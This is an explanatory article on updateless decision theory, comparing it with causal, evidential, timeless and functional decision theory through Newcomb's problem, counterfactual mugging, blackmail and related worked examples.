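# Updateless decision theory and planning treated as inference

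## Decisions that depend on predictions of the decider

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposed rule for rational choice. An agent that follows it acts on the plan that looked best by the probabilities it held before it observed anything, even when later observations make another action look better. The computer engineer Wei Dai first described the rule in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong. According to the forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, he wanted an alternative to the existing theories that would be less prone to paradox. The two leading theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), agree about most everyday choices. They disagree mainly in odd cases, typically ones where someone predicts what the agent will do and the agent's payoff depends on the prediction.

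### Expected utility, evidence and causes

CDT, EDT and UDT all rank options by expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after dull study at 1, failing after dull study at −8, passing after having fun at 5 and failing after having fun at −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. If she had used the same probability of passing for both options, not studying would have had the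 higher expected utility, because she prefers having fun whether she passes or fails. The ranking therefore depends on the probability of each outcome *if* she takes a given action, and EDT and CDT disagree about how to interpret this "if".

One reading of it is conditional probability. The probability of S conditional on A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

which makes sense only when P(A) is above zero. Conditional probability also describes learning. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before it takes any observation into account, and updating means replacing those probabilities by probabilities conditional on what it has observed. Bayes' law gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

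P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3, and the probability that the next toss lands heads rises from 3/4 to 5/6. The first toss is evidence about the second even though it has no influence on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a similar coin as a reason to doubt that decisions should be based on conditional probabilities.

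EDT keeps that reading all the same. Where x stands for everything the agent has observed and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, an EDT agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(U | a, x) = Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o).

It treats its own action as one more piece of evidence. As Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, puts it, the agent asks which choice would be the best news to hear it had made. A CDT agent instead chooses the action with the highest value of

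E(U | do(a), x) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o).

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains how to find the result of an intervention in a model made of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes. One deletes the equation for the action, replaces the action with *a* in the other equations, and leaves everything else unchanged. The effects of the action then change with *a*, while its causes stay the same. CDT has several other formulations, which give the same advice in the cases that matter below.

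Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. This example makes the causal reading attractive. An agent who believes the suggestion assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. On Schwarz's figures, the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it does not. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the agent gives up a pleasure that it believes to be harmless. Under CDT, the agent smokes because smoking adds 1 whether or not the agent has the gene.

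### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that makes the causal reading look much less attractive to many people, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if she forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and also that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

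| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is simply money, the conditional expectations are

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. It would do so even if the predictor were much less than 99% accurate, because with these payoffs one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

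A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't alter the contents, and intervening on that choice doesn't change q. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q. Two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. Schwarz also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing from her, and it seems perverse to act against the advice of someone who shares one's goals and knows all the facts.

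One-boxers answer that they end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, expect the most successful sort of agent to take one box here and to smoke in the tobacco case. Neither CDT nor standard EDT recommends both choices. Defenders of CDT reply that comparing the winnings is unfair. Schwarz likens it to noticing that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, when the ticket did not make them rich. Nearly all the one-boxers were offered a full box and nearly all the two-boxers an empty one. The argument has gone on for more than fifty years, and Sjölander still finds no consensus in 2026.

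If the predictor has not yet studied an agent that expects to meet her next year, the agent has a causal reason to become a one-boxer now, since its character will influence her forecast. CDT's defenders can accept this and still endorse two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

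Two prisoners who think alike and cannot communicate face a problem much like Newcomb's, but without the science-fiction predictor. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. Schwarz supposes that a prisoner is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice. The expected sentence is then 2.4 years conditional on silence and 4 years conditional on confessing, so an EDT agent stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, since that saves it at least a year whatever the partner does. Being predicted is an ordinary risk for a computer program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that such an agent may share its world with exact copies of itself or with others who can read its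 source code.

EDT's success with the boxes also depends on the agent not knowing what the opaque box contains. Once the agent has seen inside, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing. An EDT agent that has updated on the contents therefore takes both, just as a CDT agent would. Schwarz points out in an exercise that if the predictor threatens to reveal the contents, an EDT agent will pay her to keep quiet. On the figures above, the agent expects $990,000 if it stays ignorant and takes one box, and $11,000 if it looks and takes both, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid learning a fact relevant to its decision.

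### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case in which the agent cannot avoid learning the result of a coin toss before it decides. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent had never heard of this arrangement before and will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, to rule out the possibility that a copy of the agent in a parallel branch of the universe receives the $10,000.

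To compare the two points of view one needs the notion of a policy, a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has four policies. In Nesov's case the agent has a choice only if Omega asks for money, so just two policies are worth distinguishing: pay if asked, and refuse if asked. Before the toss each side of the coin has probability 1/2, and the values are

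pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse if asked: $0.

Anyone offered the chance to commit beforehand would take it. Nesov imagines the agent signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever turns Omega down.

Once the agent has seen tails, its probability of heads is zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. E(U | a, x) and E(U | do(a), x) give the same result here, because x already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. EDT and CDT agents therefore both refuse to pay Omega, although they disagree about Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent pays because it evaluates policies using the prior. Whether paying is rational remains in dispute.

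### Dynamic inconsistency

A decision rule is dynamically inconsistent if an agent following it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit in advance to a choice that it will reject when the moment comes. For example, someone may find $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, the preference for waiting fades. This inconsistency comes from how people discount the future, and exponential discounting removes it. Omega's request involves no delay, and the inconsistency there comes from updating on the coin.

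CDT and EDT agents stop being willing to commit at different points. In LessWrong's account, Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning the agent in detail and running the copy. A CDT agent that can commit before the scan will agree to pay, because its commitment causes the copy to pay too. After the scan, the CDT agent sees no way to influence the copy and refuses, even if nobody has looked at the coin yet. An EDT agent will still commit at that stage if it regards its own decision as strongly correlated with the copy's, as is assumed in the usual statement of the problem. It refuses only after it has seen tails.

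The effect also does not require a being with Omega's powers. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. The rules give Bob an incentive to state his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons. If she draws Low, showing the card brings p down to 0 and costs her nothing, whereas hiding it leaves p at 1/2 and costs her 25 cents, so after seeing the card she wants to show it. But if Alice would show Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws High. Showing Low cards has an expected cost of 50 cents and always hiding costs 25, so before the draw she would choose to commit to hiding either card.

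The standard analysis, on which CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega, stipulates that the agent assigns zero probability to being inside Omega's simulation. This matters if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent and asking it to pay, because the copy has the same evidence as the original, including a coin that appears to show tails. An agent that suspected it might be the copy would have an ordinary causal reason to pay, since the copy's answer determines whether the original receives $10,000. If the agent assigns probability s to being the copy and values the original's money as its own, paying is worth $10,000 × s − $100 × (1 − s), which is positive once s exceeds about 1%.

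## What updateless decision theory prescribes

A UDT agent pays Omega even if it is certain that it is not the copy. Dai (2009) reached this result in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by having the agent consider what follows if its program returns "pay" when Omega asks for money after tails, whereas a CDT agent considers what handing over the money will cause. Omega's prediction depends on what the program returns, so for a UDT agent the $10,000 counts in favour of paying even though the coin landed tails.

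### Dai's proposal of 2009

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S. It receives a string of bits, X, that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string, Y. It can't choose its output by running S, because the question is what S ought to be. Dai therefore compares the consequences of S returning Y on input X with the consequences of its returning some other string, Z.

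If another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it will receive Y, and one can trace the effect through the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences are a wider class that includes effects on programs that never call S. Suppose a program calls a subroutine S′, which has different code from S but always returns the same output for the same input. Choosing the output of S then also determines what S′ returns. S′ can also be linked to S more loosely. It might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. Omega's model of the agent is a subroutine of this kind.

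To bring in the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S, so that preferences about the world become preferences about how this program runs. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in has a list of candidate programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, a full record of how it runs: E1 for P1, E2 for P2, and so on. In the simplest case the agent values what happens in each program independently of the others. It gives each program a weight w and each of the program's histories a utility u, and the value of a whole list of histories E = (E1, E2, …) is

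U(E) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

The weights serve as the agent's prior over universes. Dai also allows the value of an event in one program to depend on what happens in another, so his general definition uses a utility function on whole lists of histories. He suggests, as a default, that the agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out that all of them physically exist.

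The agent usually can't deduce everything that follows from a given output, so it needs probabilities for the consequences. Dai assigns this job to a subroutine that he calls a "mathematical intuition" and whose workings he leaves open. For each possible output Y, the subroutine supplies a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories. S then returns the output Y* with the highest value of

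Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the lists E. Dai describes the use of expected utility here as a placeholder, because it might turn out not to be the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. He also names a second open problem, which is how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs.

### What UDT 1.0 conditions on

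Dai's first version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. LessWrong presents it as EDT with the observations left out, so that x disappears from the condition in E(U | a, x). The observation does not vanish altogether, because it is still the input to the agent's program. If S(x) stands for the output of S on input x, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

E(U | S(x) = a).

The event to the right of the bar is "S, on input x, returns a". An EDT agent conditions on two facts, that it has observed x and that it does a. The UDT 1.0 agent conditions on a single fact about its program, which can be true in a world where x never occurs. For instance, the program can be one that would pay Omega after tails even if the coin lands heads. Both sides of the coin therefore keep their prior probability of 1/2. Reading P_Y as a conditional probability is an interpretation, since Dai's definition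 requires only some distribution for each output.

Although a UDT agent never updates its prior, it often acts as though it had. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time and must state, before each draw, its probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the colour that appears, and it wants the highest average total over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Suppose that the first ball is red, and let q be the probability that the agent states next. Half of all the orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red as well. The choice of q therefore contributes

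1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the average, which is highest at q = 4/9. An agent that updated on the red ball would discard the orders that begin with white and drop the factor of 1/2. It would also state 4/9, because multiplying every option by the same positive number does not change which is best. The discarded orders make no difference either, since the answer to "the first ball was red" does not affect the score in any of them.

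Updating makes a difference when the agent's response to an observation affects what happens in worlds where it does not make that observation, or affects how likely the observation is. The blackmail case in *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, is an example. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. Omega sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule. An EDT agent that has received it reasons that paying would mean there are no termites, for a loss of $100, while refusing would mean that there are, for a loss of $10,000. It pays. Treating Omega as infallible, the expected losses by the prior are

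pay on receiving the letter: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199

refuse on receiving the letter: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100.

A UDT agent refuses to pay. Its chance of termites is 1% either way, and a policy of paying would only make it receive the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is sound.

UDT also departs from standard game theory on threats. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt down Bob and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave Alice worse off, so a CDT agent would not do it. Game theorists usually exclude plans that depend on such threats by requiring that each player's plan be rational at every point the game could reach, a condition known as subgame perfection. UDT has no such requirement. If Bob is unlikely to steal from someone who would retaliate, Alice seldom has to retaliate, and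 a policy of retaliating can be the best one according to her prior.

### Where UDT 1.0 goes wrong

UDT 1.0 evaluates one output at a time, for the input the agent has received. This fails in a simple game described on LessWrong. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets the amount it picks only if a simulation shows that it would have picked the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise it gets nothing. The agent should choose $20 whichever way the coin lands.

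Suppose that the coin has landed heads, and that the agent treats its answer to tails as independent of the answer that it is about to give. Let p be its probability that the answer to tails is "$10". If it says "$10" now, it will be paid on heads with probability p. The same holds on tails, where the two answers swap roles but must still agree. Averaging over the two sides gives

say "$10": 1/2 × $10 × p + 1/2 × $10 × p = $10 × p

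say "$20": 1/2 × $20 × (1 − p) + 1/2 × $20 × (1 − p) = $20 × (1 − p).

The agent says "$10" whenever 10p is greater than 20(1 − p), which means whenever p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, "$10" is worth $9 and "$20" is worth $2. The agent would reason the same way after tails, so it says "$10" on both sides and collects $10 every time. Its expectation about itself is correct, so experience gives it no reason to change its mind. Updating doesn't cause the trouble, since the agent gave heads and tails their prior probabilities throughout.

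An agent that expected its two answers to match would avoid the mistake, because it would compare a sure $20 with a sure $10. Dai's own example, from February 2010, shows that expecting matching answers does not always work. Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate. Each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. If the agent assumes that its copy will choose the same option, both options look worthless. If it assumes that the copy will choose the opposite option, both appear to earn $10, so it may as well choose A. The other copy runs the same program and reasons the same way, so it chooses A too.

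Dai had described UDT as a search for the best way for S to respond to all of its inputs, and had assumed that choosing each output separately would give the same result. Some readers of the 2010 example defended the original rule, pointing out that an agent would succeed if its mathematical intuition favoured A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Others replied that this builds the right answer into the probabilities without explaining where it comes from. The defence is logically correct, since UDT 1.0 allows such probabilities, but the rule then depends on the agent happening to have the right ones.

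Diffractor explains the failure by treating the versions of the agent in different situations as players in a game. They all want the highest expected utility by the prior, but the game can still have more than one Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the coin game, "$10" on both sides is one equilibrium, because a version that switched to "$20" by itself would get nothing. "$20" on both sides is another. UDT 1.0 acts like a player who takes the other players' choices as given, so it can get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

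### Choosing a whole policy

In UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, the agent first chooses a policy without using its observation. It works out the consequences of every policy it could follow and picks the best, then takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation. In the example of the two copies, there are four policies. The two that give the same option to both numbers earn nothing, and the two that give different options earn $10 for each copy. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie between the two best policies in the same way. If they both pick "A for number 1, B for number 2", one copy chooses A and the other chooses B.

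McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions in a uniform notation. For UDT 1.1 the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), with the sum taken over all possible lists of histories E.

The table shows what each symbol means, both in general and in the coin game. Here the game consists of two equally weighted programs, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails.

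| Symbol | Meaning | In the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| f | A policy, which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive | For example, "$20 after heads, $20 after tails" |
| E | A list with one execution history for each program the agent cares about | What happens in the heads program and what happens in the tails program |
| M(f, E) | The probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f | 1 for the list that the two answers in f produce, and 0 for all others |
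| U(E) | The utility of that list of histories | Half the payment on heads plus half the payment on tails |

For any given f, the probabilities M(f, E) add up to 1. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU(f) and, on receiving input x, returns f*(x). In the coin game the four policies have the values

"$20" on both sides: 1/2 × $20 + 1/2 × $20 = $20

"$10" on both sides: 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × $10 = $10

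a different answer on each side (two policies): $0.

The agent says "$20" whichever way the coin lands. It no longer needs to assign a probability to what it would have said if the coin had landed the other way, because each policy already specifies both answers.

McAllister writes the corresponding value for UDT 1.0 as EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), where M gives the probability of E if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. The formula does not specify the agent's outputs on other inputs, so M's probabilities must incorporate a guess about them. M must also be evaluated again each time an input arrives. Under UDT 1.1, the search for f* does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it. McAllister notes that M does not strictly need access to the programs' source code in either version, only enough information about them to assign the probabilities.

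The price of UDT 1.1 is the number of policies. With k possible actions and n possible observations, a policy makes one of k choices for each of the n observations, so there are

k × k × … × k (n times) = k^n

policies in all. Two actions and ten observations give 1,024. With three actions and twenty observations there are already about 3.5 billion. UDT 1.0 has only k outputs to compare for the one observation that the agent has made.

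The number of policies grows even faster when the agent acts repeatedly, because each observation is then the whole history of what it has seen. Suppose an agent makes ten moves, choosing between two actions each time, and receives one binary signal between consecutive moves. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories, so it has 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor gives the general figure as roughly |A|^(|O|^n), where |A| is the number of actions, |O| is the number of signals and n is here the number of time steps. The exponent grows exponentially with n.

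UDT 1.1 also solves only the problem of an agent coordinating with itself, because its fix for UDT 1.0 relies on every copy having the same source code and preferences. Dai had hoped that agents with different programs and goals would reach fair outcomes by reasoning about the logical links between them. He took the failure of UDT 1.0 as a bad sign for this, since such reasoning was not enough even for two copies of one agent.

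### Two separable ideas

UDT combines two ideas, either of which can be held without the other. The agent uses its prior to choose a policy, and it treats that choice as determining the output of a computation wherever that computation runs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call these ideas policy selection and logical counterfactuals. They trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and report that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the idea of reasoning about a decision algorithm's logical output.

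Much of UDT can be explained through policy selection alone. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) reduces it to choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. The problem is a game tree, a diagram of every way events might unfold, and some of its branches depend on the agent's strategy even if the agent has not yet carried it out. Once someone has drawn the tree, no uncertainty about mathematics remains, and the agent need only calculate the average payoff of each strategy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach the city. AlephNeil assigns 10 to rescue, subtracts 1 for paying, and assigns 0 to staying in the desert. If the driver predicts reliably, travellers who would pay get 9 and those who would refuse get 0. Whoever draws the tree must already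 have settled what depends on the agent's strategy, which is the question that logical counterfactuals address.

Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein show why that question matters. In both, a researcher who can predict the agent from its source code considers releasing a computer virus. The virus will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the agent pays a $100 million ransom. The researcher releases it only if she is confident the agent will pay. After the release, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and the researcher can foresee this. An agent that compares policies before the release prefers to refuse, since a known refuser never faces the virus. This holds even if the agent evaluates policies by their causal effects, provided its policy causally influences the researcher's prediction.

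In the other case, the researcher has the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself before she decides whether to use the virus. She will base her prediction on the original code, so nothing the agent does now can causally affect her prediction. A causal reasoner, even one that compares whole policies, concludes that resolving to refuse would come too late, and it would still pay the ransom. A UDT agent reasons that the original code and its present deliberation are the same computation. If the agent resolves to refuse, the researcher will infer this from the code and will not use the virus.

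In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, neither prisoner observes anything before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. A UDT agent still cooperates, because it considers only the cases in which both programs return the same output.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai was partly trying to guess the content of Yudkowsky's unpublished timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky had been discussing it on LessWrong without giving the details, and Dai opens his post by saying that he saw little hope of their appearing soon. Like a UDT agent, a TDT agent treats its choice as the output of an abstract computation that may also run inside a predictor or a copy, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin. But in its original form, TDT has the agent update on its observations before choosing, so the agent refuses Omega's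 request after seeing tails.

The theories also differ in how they work out what depends on the computation. According to LessWrong, TDT took its approach from CDT, while UDT moved toward EDT. TDT represents the computation as a variable in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and intervenes on that variable using Pearl's method. In the discussion of Dai's proposal, Yudkowsky suggested that the mathematical intuition would have to contain such a graph, but Dai did not see why UDT needed one.

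Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, is closer to UDT, because an FDT agent does not update on its observations before choosing. Using S again for the agent's decision function, the rule in *Functional Decision Theory* is to choose the action with the highest value of

E(U | do(S(x) = a)).

The only difference from the UDT 1.0 formula is the "do". When a CDT agent observes something new, it conditions on the observation and then intervenes on its action, as before. An FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different variable, the output of its decision function for the new input. To evaluate this intervention, it needs a graph of everything that depends on the output, including the predictions of anyone who models the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* takes this graph as given and describes finding a way to construct it as perhaps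 the largest open problem for the theory.

The published formula evaluates a single output, so it shares the weakness of UDT 1.0. In the coin game, an FDT agent whose graph has no link between its answers to heads and tails would hold its answer to tails fixed and could settle for $10. In a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies, which would correspond to UDT 1.1. Another footnote mentions that some supporters hope to replace the intervention with conditioning on a logical fact. That would make FDT very like UDT 1.0, but it would require conditional probabilities for events such as "S returns a" when S in fact returns something else. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Soares says that Dai is holding out for such an approach and does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs.

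### The distinction in mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish the same ideas using a more detailed kind of graph. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy when the problem has only one decision. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on this rule. Intervening on the decision cuts its link with the rule and leaves the forecast unchanged, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the forecast.

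Making both boxes transparent brings out the effect of observation. The predictor now puts the million in the second box if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take that box alone. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues calculate what each disposition is worth if the predictor is right 99% of the time:

take both boxes whatever they hold: $11,000, as in the original problem

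leave the $1,000 behind if the second box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

The second figure assumes that the agent picks up the $1,000 when the other box is empty. To achieve that figure without a prior commitment, an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it chose a rule while still conditioning on the full box, it would treat the million as certain under every rule, and the best rule would be to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless theory as one that makes both changes.

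The predictor in this version forecasts the agent's response to one particular observation. If she simply forecast what the agent would do, the problem would not make sense, because an agent that took one box only when the second box was empty could prove every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring predictions to depend on the decision rule, which is already fixed when the agent looks in the boxes. The event in UDT 1.0 has a similar form, since "S, on seeing a full box, takes one box" is either true or false even when the box is empty.

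Their classification also sorts theories by how they connect the choice with the rest of the world. Besides the evidential method of EDT and the causal method of CDT, they include a functional method, which intervenes in a logical model instead of a physical one. In a logical model, changing a program's output changes it everywhere the program runs. Each of the three methods can be used with or without updating, which gives six theories. In the table, f is the agent's policy and x its observation, and the last three columns show what each theory recommends.

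| Theory | Value of an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given a, x) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(a), x), physical model | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U given do(a), x), logical model | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given f) | one box | one box | cooperate |
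| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(f)), physical model | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E(U given do(f)), logical model | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent boxes problem, the three theories that update choose differently from the three that do not. In the identical prisoners problem, the two causal theories choose differently from the rest, and updating makes no difference. Updateless EDT and FDT agree on all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only correlations between policies and outcomes, whereas nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would discover what its logical model should contain.

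UDT's row is less clear. The comparison with EDT on LessWrong suggests updateless EDT, but the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer casts doubt on this. AlephNeil argues that a UDT agent smokes. Dai's setup assumes that the agent fully controls what its program returns. This rules out a gene that partly writes the program in advance, and so removes the gene's correlation with the choice. An evidential agent whose policy was still correlated with the gene would abstain. MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but prefer to class its notion of dependence with FDT's, partly because of this apparent disagreement over smoking. They add that the comparison is hard to settle while neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition.

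## Whether it is rational to ignore what one has seen

A UDT agent goes on acting on its prior after it has learned more, and many philosophers think this is simply a mistake. The main argument in its favour starts from dynamic inconsistency:

1. An agent that reasons well has nothing to gain by binding its later self.
2. If an agent could bind its later self before observing anything, it would choose the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior.
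3. An agent that reasons well therefore follows that policy even when nothing binds it.

The conclusion follows if binding is free and if other agents treat a bound agent the same as an unbound one that acts the same way. An agent whose unbound choices amounted to a worse policy would then gain by binding itself to the better one. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, an agent that expects to refuse Omega would pay up to $4,950 before the coin toss for a contract that forced it to hand over the $100.

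### Why an agent would bind itself

An agent would bind itself to the policy with the highest prior value only if it already evaluates policies as a UDT agent does, or if it acts before anyone has studied it. A CDT agent that Omega has already scanned, for example, would not bind itself to pay. An agent may also never have had the chance to bind itself. Nesov's agent hears of Omega's bargain after the coin has landed, so it never considered the bargain beforehand. In that case, the prior is a hypothetical starting point and need not match anything the agent once believed.

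Defenders of CDT usually reject the claim that a good reasoner never gains by binding itself. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Other people may reward an agent for being disposed to choose badly. In an extreme example from the debate around *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a June 2026 post, a government tortures everyone who accepts FDT. FDT's supporters would then gain by binding themselves to another theory, but this would not be evidence that FDT is false. One reader replied that anyone can invent such a law against any theory, and that this is why people call these problems unfair.

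Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz doubts that this restriction is neutral. A CDT agent will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

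Some formal work is about when an agent would leave its own decision rule unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. Such results can show that a UDT agent would not want to bind itself under stated conditions, but not that rationality requires an agent to be such an agent.

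### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz's objections to ignoring observations apply equally to UDT. In one of his cases, a man must pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a ruinous indiscretion from becoming public. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting his response, and the man knows he will never face a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

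*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is alone in the universe. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left, although it knows that it will burn.

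If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and D is the amount of money that the agent would consider as bad to lose as burning to death, the expected losses by the prior are

take Left on seeing a bomb: 10^−24 × D

take Right on seeing a bomb: about $100.

A UDT agent takes Left unless D is more than $10^26. One commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves Left empty, and if it makes an error, the agent loses only $100. UDT agrees with CDT and EDT on this version, so the objection applies only to the version in which the simulated agent sees a bomb.

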